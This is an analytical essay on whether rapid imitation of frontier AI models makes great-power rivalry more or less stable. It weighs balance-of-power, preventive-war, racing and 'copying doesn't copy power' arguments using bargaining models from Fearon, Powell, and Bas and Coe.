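# Does Rapid Imitation of Frontier AI Stabilize or Destabilize a World of Several Powers?

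## What is copied, and what stability means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models first, and rivals have recently matched the models within months. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how the spread of one state's advantage to others affects peace, and AI is an unusually fast case of such spread. Some expect quick imitation to keep the major states evenly matched and therefore cautious. Others expect a leading state to attack while it is still ahead, or expect everyone to race harder and more carelessly. Still others doubt that a copied model changes the balance of power much.

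A recent example gives an idea of how quickly followers catch up. At the start of September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. On November 4 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, the trained parameters that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two on a common scale of test results and found them level. That puts the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it, at 64 days. Moonshot's customers could already use the model over the internet from October 23, so 52 days is also a reasonable count. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what American and Chinese laboratories could do on a given day may have been rather different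 from the gap between their public releases.

Governments had already begun to worry. After a strong open Chinese model appeared in July, Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Chinese researchers warned that AI was speeding up decisions and had "reduced the scope for diplomacy", and Europeans feared dependence on both superpowers. None of these concerns settles whether a lead of about two months makes states safer from one another or more likely to fight.

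### What a rival can copy

Imitation, or copying, means reaching a capability that another developer reached first. A follower may rediscover the method, read about it in an open publication, steal it, or use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. A follower that has copied a model has not necessarily caught up, because it may get the model's abilities without the means to build the next model or to use models at scale.

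Moonshot AI matched the abilities of frontier models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A company's own comparisons deserve some suspicion, but outsiders broadly agreed. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58 for Opus 5.5, and that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before.

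The means to build the next model are harder to come by. They include skilled staff, data and above all compute, the hardware and running time used for training. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power overseas. A US rule in force since November 19 threatens that access by requiring licences. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed the November date for its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the exact delays may be off. But the dependence they describe is plausible, because a developer that learns from a stronger model's answers loses time when the owner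 shuts it out. Followers do look for workarounds. Z.AI released a smaller model that same week and says that a new design lets it perform like models three or four times its size.

Using a model at scale takes yet more hardware. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on some tests, but the company could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. In July, days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because two days of demand had nearly used up its chip capacity, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

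A state that wanted millions of copies working on logistics or weapons research would meet the same limit. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026), proposes tracking National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality. Nobody publishes that number, but Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives a rough substitute: in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 percent. If both ran the same model on all of their clusters, the United States would have five copies at work for every Chinese one. These figures are a year and a half old, and private companies own much of the hardware. Even chips are not enough if an army or ministry cannot reorganize itself around what the models do. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary,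 compared this problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut, and told Pruet and colleagues that the effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation.

Open weights therefore have an uneven effect. On November 4, everyone with suitable hardware gained Kimi's abilities at once, but the distribution of training capacity and of chips for running models did not change.

### What stability means

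The word "stability" has caused at least as much confusion. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) makes the classic claim that wars become rarer and less intense as a world of two great powers turns into a world of several. Deutsch and Singer used "stability" to mean that the system keeps its essential characteristics, no single nation comes to dominate it, most of its members survive, and no large-scale war breaks out. The researchers at OpenAI define international security even more loosely, as whatever maintains "peace and stability in relations among states". That definition suits a survey but is less useful for judging fast imitation, which could bring one of these goods and undermine another.

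Stability can mean three things that should be kept separate: a low risk of war, the absence of an arms race in which each side builds faster because the other does, and an unchanged distribution of power.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose state A has 80 percent of a region's military power and land, and state B has the rest. B copies A's AI, uses it effectively in its military, and matches A's power within five years. Many people would call the new balance more stable, but B now has half of the power and only a fifth of the land, so it will want more. A could foresee this from the first year and had reason to fight before B caught up. A successful strike on B's laboratories would have preserved the old distribution of power, but it would have meant war.

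*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) formalizes this. In its model, war is least likely when the distribution of power matches the distribution of benefits such as territory, and it generally becomes more likely as the gap between the two grows. An even balance of power is therefore safest only where the states have also divided the benefits evenly. The model contradicts, as general rules, both the view that war is least likely when power is even and the rival view that it is least likely when one state is far stronger. Earlier attempts to settle that dispute with data had given contradictory results.

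A rivalry can also be unstable in the arms-race sense while being stable in other senses. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

### Why states attack early, and why they arm

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb. A pre-emptive attack answers a threat that seems immediate, as when Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967 while Egyptian troops were massing near the border. Levy insisted on this distinction in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) because the preventive motive comes from leaders' perception that their state is declining and their fear of what will follow. Worry about a rival's AI is mostly preventive, although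 a government that expected AI-directed cyberattacks within days could also have a pre-emptive motive.

States also arm out of fear, without wanting to attack anyone. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they do the same. For instance, a government that trains a model to find security flaws in its own networks also acquires a tool for breaking into its neighbour's, and the neighbour will want one too.

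The danger depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending on the same budget. If a model finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, money spent on breaking into systems achieves more than money spent on protecting them.

A multipolar world has three or more states strong enough to shape world politics, as Europe did in 1914 with Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary. AI is not yet multipolar by that standard. Segal describes it as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, while middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope power will be spread more widely. Segal thinks the middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy and capital and begin to improve themselves. Fast copying is one of the few things that could let them catch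 up anyway.

Deutsch and Singer thought multipolar systems were much more stable than tight bipolar ones, but that even they destroy themselves in the long run. They wrote that a shift toward several powers in the 1960s might give mankind more time if the spread of nuclear weapons "could be slowed down or controlled". Their hope for a multipolar world therefore depended on the most dangerous technology of the day not spreading fast, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply their argument to AI.

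### How wide the gap is, and how fast it closes

A lag of 64 days measures the size of a gap, but not whether the gap is closing. If a follower stays exactly three months behind for a decade, the leader never expects to become the weaker side and has little to prevent. But a leader whose follower goes from three years behind to three months behind in a single year will expect to be overtaken if it extends that trend. Levy treats how fast a state expects to decline and how far behind it expects to end up as separate causes of the preventive motive. The likelihood of a later war and the chances of winning also affect the motive.

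Public discussion mostly fails to distinguish the two. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts believed it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". But the lag of the best open-weight model grew from 64 days on November 4 to 93 days on December 3, by Raschka's count, because no better open-weight model came out in between. The lag grows by a day every day between such releases, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether the gap is narrowing over time.

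A gap in time also does not translate directly into a gap in power. Pruet and colleagues imagine a nation that is permanently behind the leader in AI and can either attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker nation does worse by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves in jumps that quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, even a small lead is frightening, and the weaker nation has a stronger reason to strike first. Here the potential attacker is the follower, whereas in Levy's account it is the declining state. Fast copying ought to calm the follower, which can expect to have the new capability soon, and it may alarm the leader for the same reason. Time matters to both because, as the OpenAI researchers argue, a nation is less likely to act in haste if it believes it can develop a response before it suffers harm.

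Copying changes relations among followers as well as between leader and follower. Two hostile neighbours that download the same weights on the same day start with the same AI capability, however far they are from the frontier, but the one with more chips or a more adaptable army then gains an advantage. This can shift the regional balance of power even if neither country has built a frontier model.

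Pruet and colleagues warn that if reaching important thresholds becomes very cheap, small groups might develop destabilizing military capabilities. Threatening retaliation works much less well against a group with no territory to lose than against another government, so copying that evens out power among states could leave all of them more exposed to such groups.

### Four views

The people who disagree about rapid imitation hold, broadly, one of four views.

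- Copying keeps power balanced. When rivals match each new model within months, no state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others lastingly, and so there is less to win by attacking and less to fear from being behind.
- Expected catch-up leads to war. A leader that sees its advantage slipping away may prefer to fight while it is still ahead, because the follower cannot bind itself today to use its later strength gently.
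- Close rivals race harder and take fewer precautions. If a month of safety testing can cost a developer first place, the developer and its government will be tempted to skip the month, and the result may be accidents and an arms race even if no war comes.
- Copying a model does not copy power. National strength also depends on compute, on organization and on practice, none of which anyone can download, so imitation shifts the balance among states more slowly than test scores suggest.

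Only the balancing view and the war view directly contradict each other, since both concern the risk of war. The racing view is mainly about arms races and is compatible with either. People who doubt that copying a model copies power dispute a premise of both the balancing and war views, that a state which matches its rival's model has roughly matched its rival.

That premise is partly an empirical claim about how much of the training capacity and working hardware follows once the abilities have spread. The likelihood of war rather than balance depends heavily on whether leaders believe the gap is closing or holding steady, and on whether AI brings its advantages gradually or in jumps. It also depends on whether AI in many hands favours attack or defence, and on whether a strike on a rival's AI programme could succeed, since a leader has little reason to start a preventive war that would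 leave the programme intact. The racing view depends on whether developers test less when a rival is two months behind them.

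## The view that copying keeps power balanced

The argument that fast imitation stabilizes the world starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another. Each must provide for its own security, and a state that ignores a rival's successful weapon may lose the next war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that this pressure makes rivals copy whatever works. For instance, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other European armies set up general staffs on the Prussian model. Waltz applied the same reasoning to the atomic bomb in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Great powers usually copy a new weapon after one of them introduces it, he argued, so it was no surprise that the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

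If that is right, a government that falls behind in AI will try hard to catch up. Whether it can do so quickly depends on the technology.

### Why a lead in AI may not last

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which have many civilian uses, and contrasts it with stealth technology, which has only military uses and which rivals found unusually hard to copy. Nineteenth-century armies valued railways for moving troops, but commercial demand for fast shipping helped spread dense rail networks around the world, so it was difficult for any country to keep an advantage. AI companies sell widely, compete for profits and often share their tools, as Google did when it made TensorFlow open source in 2015. When others can adopt a technology quickly, being first gives less of an advantage.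 Horowitz adds in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that competitors gain something merely from learning that a task can be done, even if they do not know how.

Some military AI may spread more slowly. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial counterpart, so armies would probably develop it in secret and rivals would find it hard to copy. In this case, Horowitz expects the United States, China and Russia to compete mainly with one another and most other countries to gain little.

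Both works are about narrow AI, which does a single kind of task. The later one makes an exception for a general system that could write other algorithms and work in many fields. Horowitz thought such a system would give its first owner a substantial advantage. Today's frontier models write software and work in many fields, yet rivals match them within months, so the argument from commerce has held up in a case where Horowitz doubted it. The exception could still matter if a model sped up work on its successors so much that rivals fell further behind with each copy.

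A lead that will soon vanish is also less useful to the state that has it. Suppose a state is two months ahead in military planning software but needs six months to assemble an invasion force. Its rival will have the same software before the invasion starts, so the leader gains little and the rival has less reason to panic. The argument is weaker for attacks that take days, such as sabotaging a power grid over the internet, because even a brief lead is long enough to carry one out.

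### Knowing what a rival has

Copying might also calm states by making them less ignorant of one another. The political scientist Sarah Kreps treats ignorance as the main danger in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Before it arrives, the world passes through what she calls a "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know that something powerful is coming but not how far their rivals have got or how those rivals would react to a threat. Governments that lack this knowledge assume the worst. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She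 would prefer to get through the pre-AGI zone quickly, provided that governments can see roughly how much progress others have made.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose simulations produced similar results would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps thinks the sameness that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be a virtue in a crisis. But it could just as well be a weakness, because two governments that rely on copies of one model will share its mistakes, and neither will have an independent forecast to catch them. Kreps concedes that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions if governments treat their output as neutral truth.

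Her argument is about fast development, but it also applies to fast copying. An analyst in Delhi who wants to know what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do can download the model and try it instead of relying on spies in Beijing. Kreps welcomes the American government's support for open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because these models give everyone a shared technical baseline that outsiders can audit.

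Released models may not reveal a rival's full capabilities because, as Raschka warned, companies may have stronger private ones. Analysts also cannot learn from a copy how a rival's army is using its own. Horowitz doubted that fast diffusion would end this kind of fear, since progress in AI is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier. Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. She admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off, and suggests that China might prefer secrecy. So far, though, American companies have been more secretive about model weights, keeping their strongest models private while China's Moonshot published the weights of Kimi.

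Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, whose chapter in the same collection warns that speed makes developers careless, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they have less to gain by hurrying through it.

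### How far the nuclear argument carries over

The best-known claim that a dangerous technology can calm states as it spreads is about nuclear weapons. Waltz concluded that more nuclear states "may be better". He held that a nuclear-armed enemy makes a government cautious because the damage from war would be both enormous and easy to foresee. Leaders can hope to win a conventional war and expect limited losses even in defeat, but in a nuclear war they have to ask how many cities they would lose. Exact numbers of warheads hardly matter, because if a small state deployed ten real weapons and ten dummies, an attacker could never be sure of destroying all the real ones. In 1962, American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest.

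Scott Sagan answered that "more will be worse" in a book he wrote with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz reasoned from every government's interest in survival. Sagan argued that the armed forces handling the weapons may not behave as deterrence requires, because they have accidents, follow rigid routines and develop biases of their own. A 2009 Arms Control Wonk post, *Kenneth Waltz*, called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

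Waltz's argument is much weaker when applied to AI. He counted only seven nuclear states after 35 years and thought this slow spread fortunate, because rapid changes can be unsettling. He also thought that unstable governments were the least likely to start a bomb programme, because finishing one takes years of steady administration. Open weights spread within days of release, and an unstable government with suitable hardware can use them as easily as a stable one.

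Waltz observed that improving one side's missiles does not make the other side's obsolete, since missiles do not have to fight one another. This is often not true of AI. In cyberspace, AI is closer to the battleship, which does fight its own kind. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made older battleships obsolete. Similarly, a new model that searches a network for flaws competes directly with the older model that guards it, so being two months behind in AI could matter more than having old warheads.

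The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI as deterrents is that states know what a warhead does to a city but are less certain what a rival's AI would do in a war. Without that certainty, evenly matched states may still fight. Waltz noted that France and Germany believed their forces were about equal in 1914, and that both hoped to win. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he also thought that if a nuclear war did begin, the shock of a few warheads would probably bring rapid de-escalation. An exchange of cyberattacks has no obvious equivalent to that shock. If nuclear-armed states stay cautious because AI leaves their second-strike forces intact, the cause will be their nuclear weapons and not the copying of AI.

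One of Waltz's premises fits AI better than it fits nuclear weapons. He thought states could easily hide warheads because they are small and light, and model weights are even easier to hide. A rival that has copied a model is therefore hard to disarm completely, although the data centres that run the model are large and visible. Sagan's main premise also applies to AI. Companies, ministries and armies all use AI, and every new copy adds an organization that might mishandle it.

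### Two powers or several

Waltz's work is difficult to cite in support of copying that creates many AI powers, because he considered two great powers safer than several. He was relaxed about more countries getting the bomb partly because he thought the world would stay bipolar. With two great powers, each knows who its main enemy is and relies on its own strength. Waltz pointed out that in 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of its alliance's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's, so neither depended heavily on allies. With several great powers, a country's safety depends on allies who may change sides, and governments misjudge coalitions more easily than a single opponent.

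Deutsch and Singer preferred a world of several powers for two reasons. With many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely and leaves more states able to mediate. Each power must also divide its attention among more rivals, so any one arms race is less likely to escalate.

Both positions rely on simple arithmetic. With *n* powers, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might quarrel, and each power can give each of the others an average of 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention.

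| Powers | Pairs that might quarrel | Average attention to each other power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

More pairs of powers create more chances for both friendship and war. Suppose the risk of war within a pair is small and proportional to the attention its members give each other. If there are five powers instead of two, and each divides its attention evenly among the other four, the risk in each pair falls to a quarter. But there are now ten pairs instead of one, so the total risk is about two and a half times as high. Deutsch and Singer's argument therefore requires the risk in each pair to fall faster than attention does. They suggested that it might, because states may have to give a quarrel some minimum of attention before it can lead to fighting. If most quarrels among five powers get less than that minimum, war becomes rarer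 even though there are more pairs.

AI could weaken this argument. Attention is scarce because a foreign ministry has a limited number of analysts, but a government running thousands of copies of a capable model might watch seven rivals as closely as it once watched one. Better analysis could also reduce the miscalculation that Waltz feared, so AI's effect on attention does not settle the dispute in favour of two powers.

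Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* tests both positions on data about the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and argues that they are more compatible than they look. A world can be bipolar because two states hold most of the power, or because alliances divide everyone into two hostile camps. Wayman found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. Division into two camps was associated with more war in the twentieth century but apparently with less in the nineteenth. Major powers rarely fight one another, so these correlations rest on few large wars, and the Cold War had nuclear weapons as well as two dominant states. Separating the two kinds of bipolarity is still useful, because by Wayman's reasoning the safest combination is two dominant powers with loose camps, as in Europe in the early 1970s, and the most dangerous is several powers in two tight camps, as in the Second World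 War.

### What open weights give middle powers

Copying could lead to either combination, depending on what happens to middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, estimate that the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers, in addition to their hold on computing power. Most middle powers use AI through foreign companies' products. They cannot stockpile it like oil or ammunition, because each query runs on machines that a foreign government can block them from using. Segal adds that companies might also cut off a weaker state, for instance in a tax dispute.

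Open weights remove part of this dependence. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and owns a data centre can keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing decides. It can also refuse a bad deal because it already has a model it can use. Rich countries with small populations may gain the most. Horowitz mentions Australia and Canada, which often struggle to recruit soldiers and could use machines for some of the work.

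This independence fades without new releases. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that a model running on a country's own machines quickly falls behind if nobody updates it, and that the chips come from supply chains under American control. In February they wrote that fast following let middle powers trail the frontier by about a year, but they were unsure whether this would last. By November anyone with the hardware could trail by about two months, but only because the Chinese company Moonshot had done the copying and published the result. If Moonshot stopped publishing, India or Canada would need another supplier or a far larger programme of its own.

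Open weights are therefore unlikely to turn middle powers into great powers, but they may make these countries less dependent on either camp. Two states would still dominate, but the camps around them would loosen, which is safer by Wayman's reasoning. This is probably the most convincing version of the balancing view. It does not require AI to create new great powers, so it also avoids Waltz's main complaint about multipolar worlds.

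This view depends on Washington and Beijing letting other countries stay unaligned. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe Malaysia as courting AI investment from both, while the United Kingdom seems to be aligning more and more closely with the American industry. If the United States asked its allies to give up Chinese models in return for access to American ones, more countries would have to choose a side, and copied AI would then strengthen the members of two increasingly tight blocs.

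### Getting to an even balance

Even if equal powers are peaceful, a weaker power must first catch up, and a stronger one may be tempted to attack before it does. Waltz recognized this temptation, and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's early nuclear programme. Neither did, which gives some support to those who expect copying to end peacefully. But once a state can reliably destroy its enemy's cities, further progress in its nuclear programme matters much less, and no such point is in sight for AI. Each new frontier model reopens the gap that the last copy closed, so leaders face the temptation again every few months. Defenders of the balancing view can answer that governments will get used to many small gaps, which are less alarming than one large one. That seems right while the gaps stay small, but nobody can know in advance which model rivals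 will fail to match.

States with equal means may also leave the balancing to others, because resisting an aggressor is a heavy burden. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reason to fear Germany, and each hoped that another would do most of the work of stopping it. Waltz thought such failures were more likely among several great powers, where it is less clear who is responsible, than between two, where neither can leave the job to anyone else. Copying a model doesn't fix this. If an aggressor used AI to shut down a neighbour's power grid, five states with the same model might all be able to help, but each could wait for one of the other four to act. Uncertainty about who had launched the attack would give them another reason to wait.

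## The view that expected catch-up leads to war

Even if no government is greedy, confused or reckless, one can be tempted to attack before a rival catches up because states cannot make binding promises about what they will do when they are stronger.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys things both sides want, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is that states fight anyway. Suppose state A has a 70 percent chance of winning a territory worth 100, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 60 to A and 20 to its opponent. Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

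Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Fearon is less persuaded by a third explanation, that some prizes are impossible to divide, since governments can usually take turns or trade one issue for another.

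AI creates plenty of private information. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running inside them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government also might not know that a rival had already broken into its networks. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

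Published models reduce this ignorance a little, but better information does not always make war less likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. In 1938 British officials were unsure whether Austria and the Sudetenland would satisfy Hitler. By August 1939 they were much more certain that no terms they could accept would satisfy him, and they were more willing to fight. Powell concludes that some pairs of states would fight even if they knew everything about each other.

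The commitment problem can explain such wars. A follower that expects to match the leader next year may sincerely promise to leave the present division of territory or markets alone. But once it is stronger, it can get better terms by threatening to fight, and no court will enforce its promise. The leader may therefore go to war now even if it does not expect an attack, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

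German leaders had this fear in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans without invading Germany. The Russians might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this fear produced the war by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made German leaders more willing to risk war.

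### How fast a decline must be

Fearon's model shows how large a decline has to be before it breaks a bargain. Two states divide a prize, such as control of a region's trade, which yields 1 each period forever. Both value a gain next period at *d* = 0.9 times the same gain now, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize permanently. Fighting causes the declining state a one-time loss of *c* = 1, and its chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. Both states know all these numbers and are risk-neutral. Each period the rising state proposes a split, and the declining state accepts it or fights.

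If the declining state fights now, it can expect

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If it accepts, it can get at most the whole prize this period, which is 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to keep it from fighting, so its future will be worth only what a war would be worth then. Accepting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*[*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

The state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

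*p*₁ − *dp*₂ > (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)²*c*.

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in one period. The left-hand side is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, so the declining state fights. War is worth 6 to it, and the best peace is worth 4.6. To close that gap, the rising state would have to hand over 2.4 times the whole prize this period, which is impossible. It could promise the rest later, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

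If the same fall comes in ten steps of 0.02, the rising state can always afford to keep the peace.

| Change in the declining state's chance of winning | *p*₁ − 0.9*p*₂ | Share of this period's prize needed for peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.50 at once | 0.25 | 240% | War |
| 0.70 to 0.68, first of ten steps | 0.088 | 78% | Peace |
| 0.52 to 0.50, last of ten steps | 0.07 | 60% | Peace |

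The declining state ends up equally weak whether it declines quickly or slowly, but a slow decline leaves time to compensate it. If it starts at 0.70, a fall of about 4.4 percentage points in one period is enough to lead it to war.

The result depends heavily on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the ten small steps take a decade. If it is a month, a government with about the same patience over a year would have a discount factor of about 0.99 per month. Suppose war still costs a tenth of the prize's total value. The first fall from 0.70 to 0.68 then gives 0.027 on the left-hand side and 0.011 on the right, so the declining state fights immediately. Losing twenty points over ten months is dangerous even though each monthly loss is small. Krainin (2015) reached a related conclusion, that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Dividing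 AI progress into many small steps therefore does not remove the danger if the steps come every few weeks.

Powell showed that the same mechanism applies more widely. Bargains break down when one side's power grows in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides would share under peace. This also covers pre-emptive attacks. If surprise is valuable, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and being struck first cuts it to 40. If war destroys only a tenth of the prize, any division leaves at least one side better off striking first. AI-directed cyberattacks could create such a situation if the first hour decided the outcome.

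The cost of war, by contrast, discourages the declining state from attacking. In the example of the sudden fall from 0.70 to 0.50, war stops being worthwhile once it costs that state more than 6, or 60 percent of everything the prize will ever yield. A nuclear war would surely cost more than that. The argument therefore applies to the United States and China only if one of them believes that a war would stay limited, or that the other's AI might leave it disarmed or at the other's mercy for good. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector don't have this reason for caution.

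### Why the follower may be calmer

A follower can also start a preventive war, to stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Suppose a rival's new model lowers the follower's share of the prize by 0.2 per period for *T* periods, until the follower catches up. Its total loss, discounted as before, is

0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(*T*−1)) = 2 × (1 − 0.9^*T*).

Now suppose the follower could start a war that would certainly remove the lead immediately, at a loss to itself of 1. It would lose only 0.38 from a two-period lead, so it is better off waiting. It would lose 0.94 from a six-period lead and 1.04 from a seven-period lead, so war is worthwhile only when the lead would last at least seven periods. Even a permanent lead would mean a loss of 2, so an attack with an even chance of working would have an expected benefit of at most 1, which is no more than the loss from the war.

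Fast copying therefore tempts the leader to strike and calms the follower. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. It asks how Washington could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Convincing them would be difficult, because America's conduct today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far fewer constraints, and because governments and their aims change. But a rival that expects to catch up only needs to believe that Washington will keep its promise until then.

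Waiting looks much worse if the follower thinks it will never catch up. The LessWrong post gives a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government that believed this would take little comfort from having matched every previous model within months. Rendall and colleagues mention the opposing view that espionage could make any such advantage short-lived. If spies could copy a superintelligent system as quickly as companies copy today's models, the follower would again have reason to wait.

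The leader's temptation to attack is also limited if its lead is brief, since the lead may end before its forces are ready. The dangerous case is a leader that has held a large advantage long enough for it to become useful and suddenly expects to lose it.

### When a copy may or may not succeed

In Fearon's model, the leading state knows exactly when it will decline, but real governments have to guess whether and when a rival will copy a technology. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, include this uncertainty in a model of two states bargaining. In each period, a state without a new weapon has some chance of getting it. The paper illustrates the model with muskets and atomic bombs.

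Suppose the leader alone has the weapon. Let *P* be its chance of winning now, *Q* its chance once the follower has the weapon too, and *L* the chance that the follower gets it in the next period. War costs the leader *a* and the follower *b* in every period from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader attacks if

*P* − *a* + 9*L*(*P* − *Q*) > 1 + 9*L*(*a* + *b*).

The multiplier 9 is 0.9/(1 − 0.9), the present value of receiving 1 in every future period. A bigger shift, *P* − *Q*, makes war more attractive, but the shift can cause war only if it exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If *P* = 0.70, *Q* = 0.50, and each side's cost is 0.05, the leader attacks when the chance of copying exceeds about 39 percent per period. At 10 percent, it prefers to enjoy its monopoly while it lasts.

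This weakens the case that fast copying brings peace. If a period is a year and rivals usually match a frontier model within months, copying is almost certain in each period, and only the size of the shift and the cost of war can keep the leader from attacking.

Bas and Coe also find that war is more likely when the shift in power is durable. AI looks safer in this respect, because the leader often releases a better model soon after a follower catches up with its current one. Suppose that in Fearon's model the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.50 for one period and then returns permanently to 0.70. The best peaceful offer is now worth 5.86 instead of 4.6, against 6 for war. War is still slightly better, but peace would be better if fighting did slightly more damage to that state. A leader that is confident about its next model therefore has much less reason to fight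 over the current one.

The leader may also wait before attacking, because a rival's chance of success usually rises as its programme advances, and there is little point in fighting a war years before the danger arrives. But waiting is risky, since the rival may succeed earlier than expected. The rival has good reason to hide its progress, because a leader that could watch every step could tell when success was near and attack just before it.

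War can break out even before either side has the weapon. Bas and Coe find that the risk then depends on how unequal the two states' prospects are and how much they fear that whichever gets the weapon first will start a war to keep its monopoly. Suppose two equal states are both working on a system that would raise its sole owner's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent. If one has a 40 percent chance of finishing next period and the other has a 20 percent chance, the slower state can expect its chance of winning to fall by 6 points on average. It might therefore consider fighting even though neither state has gained anything yet.

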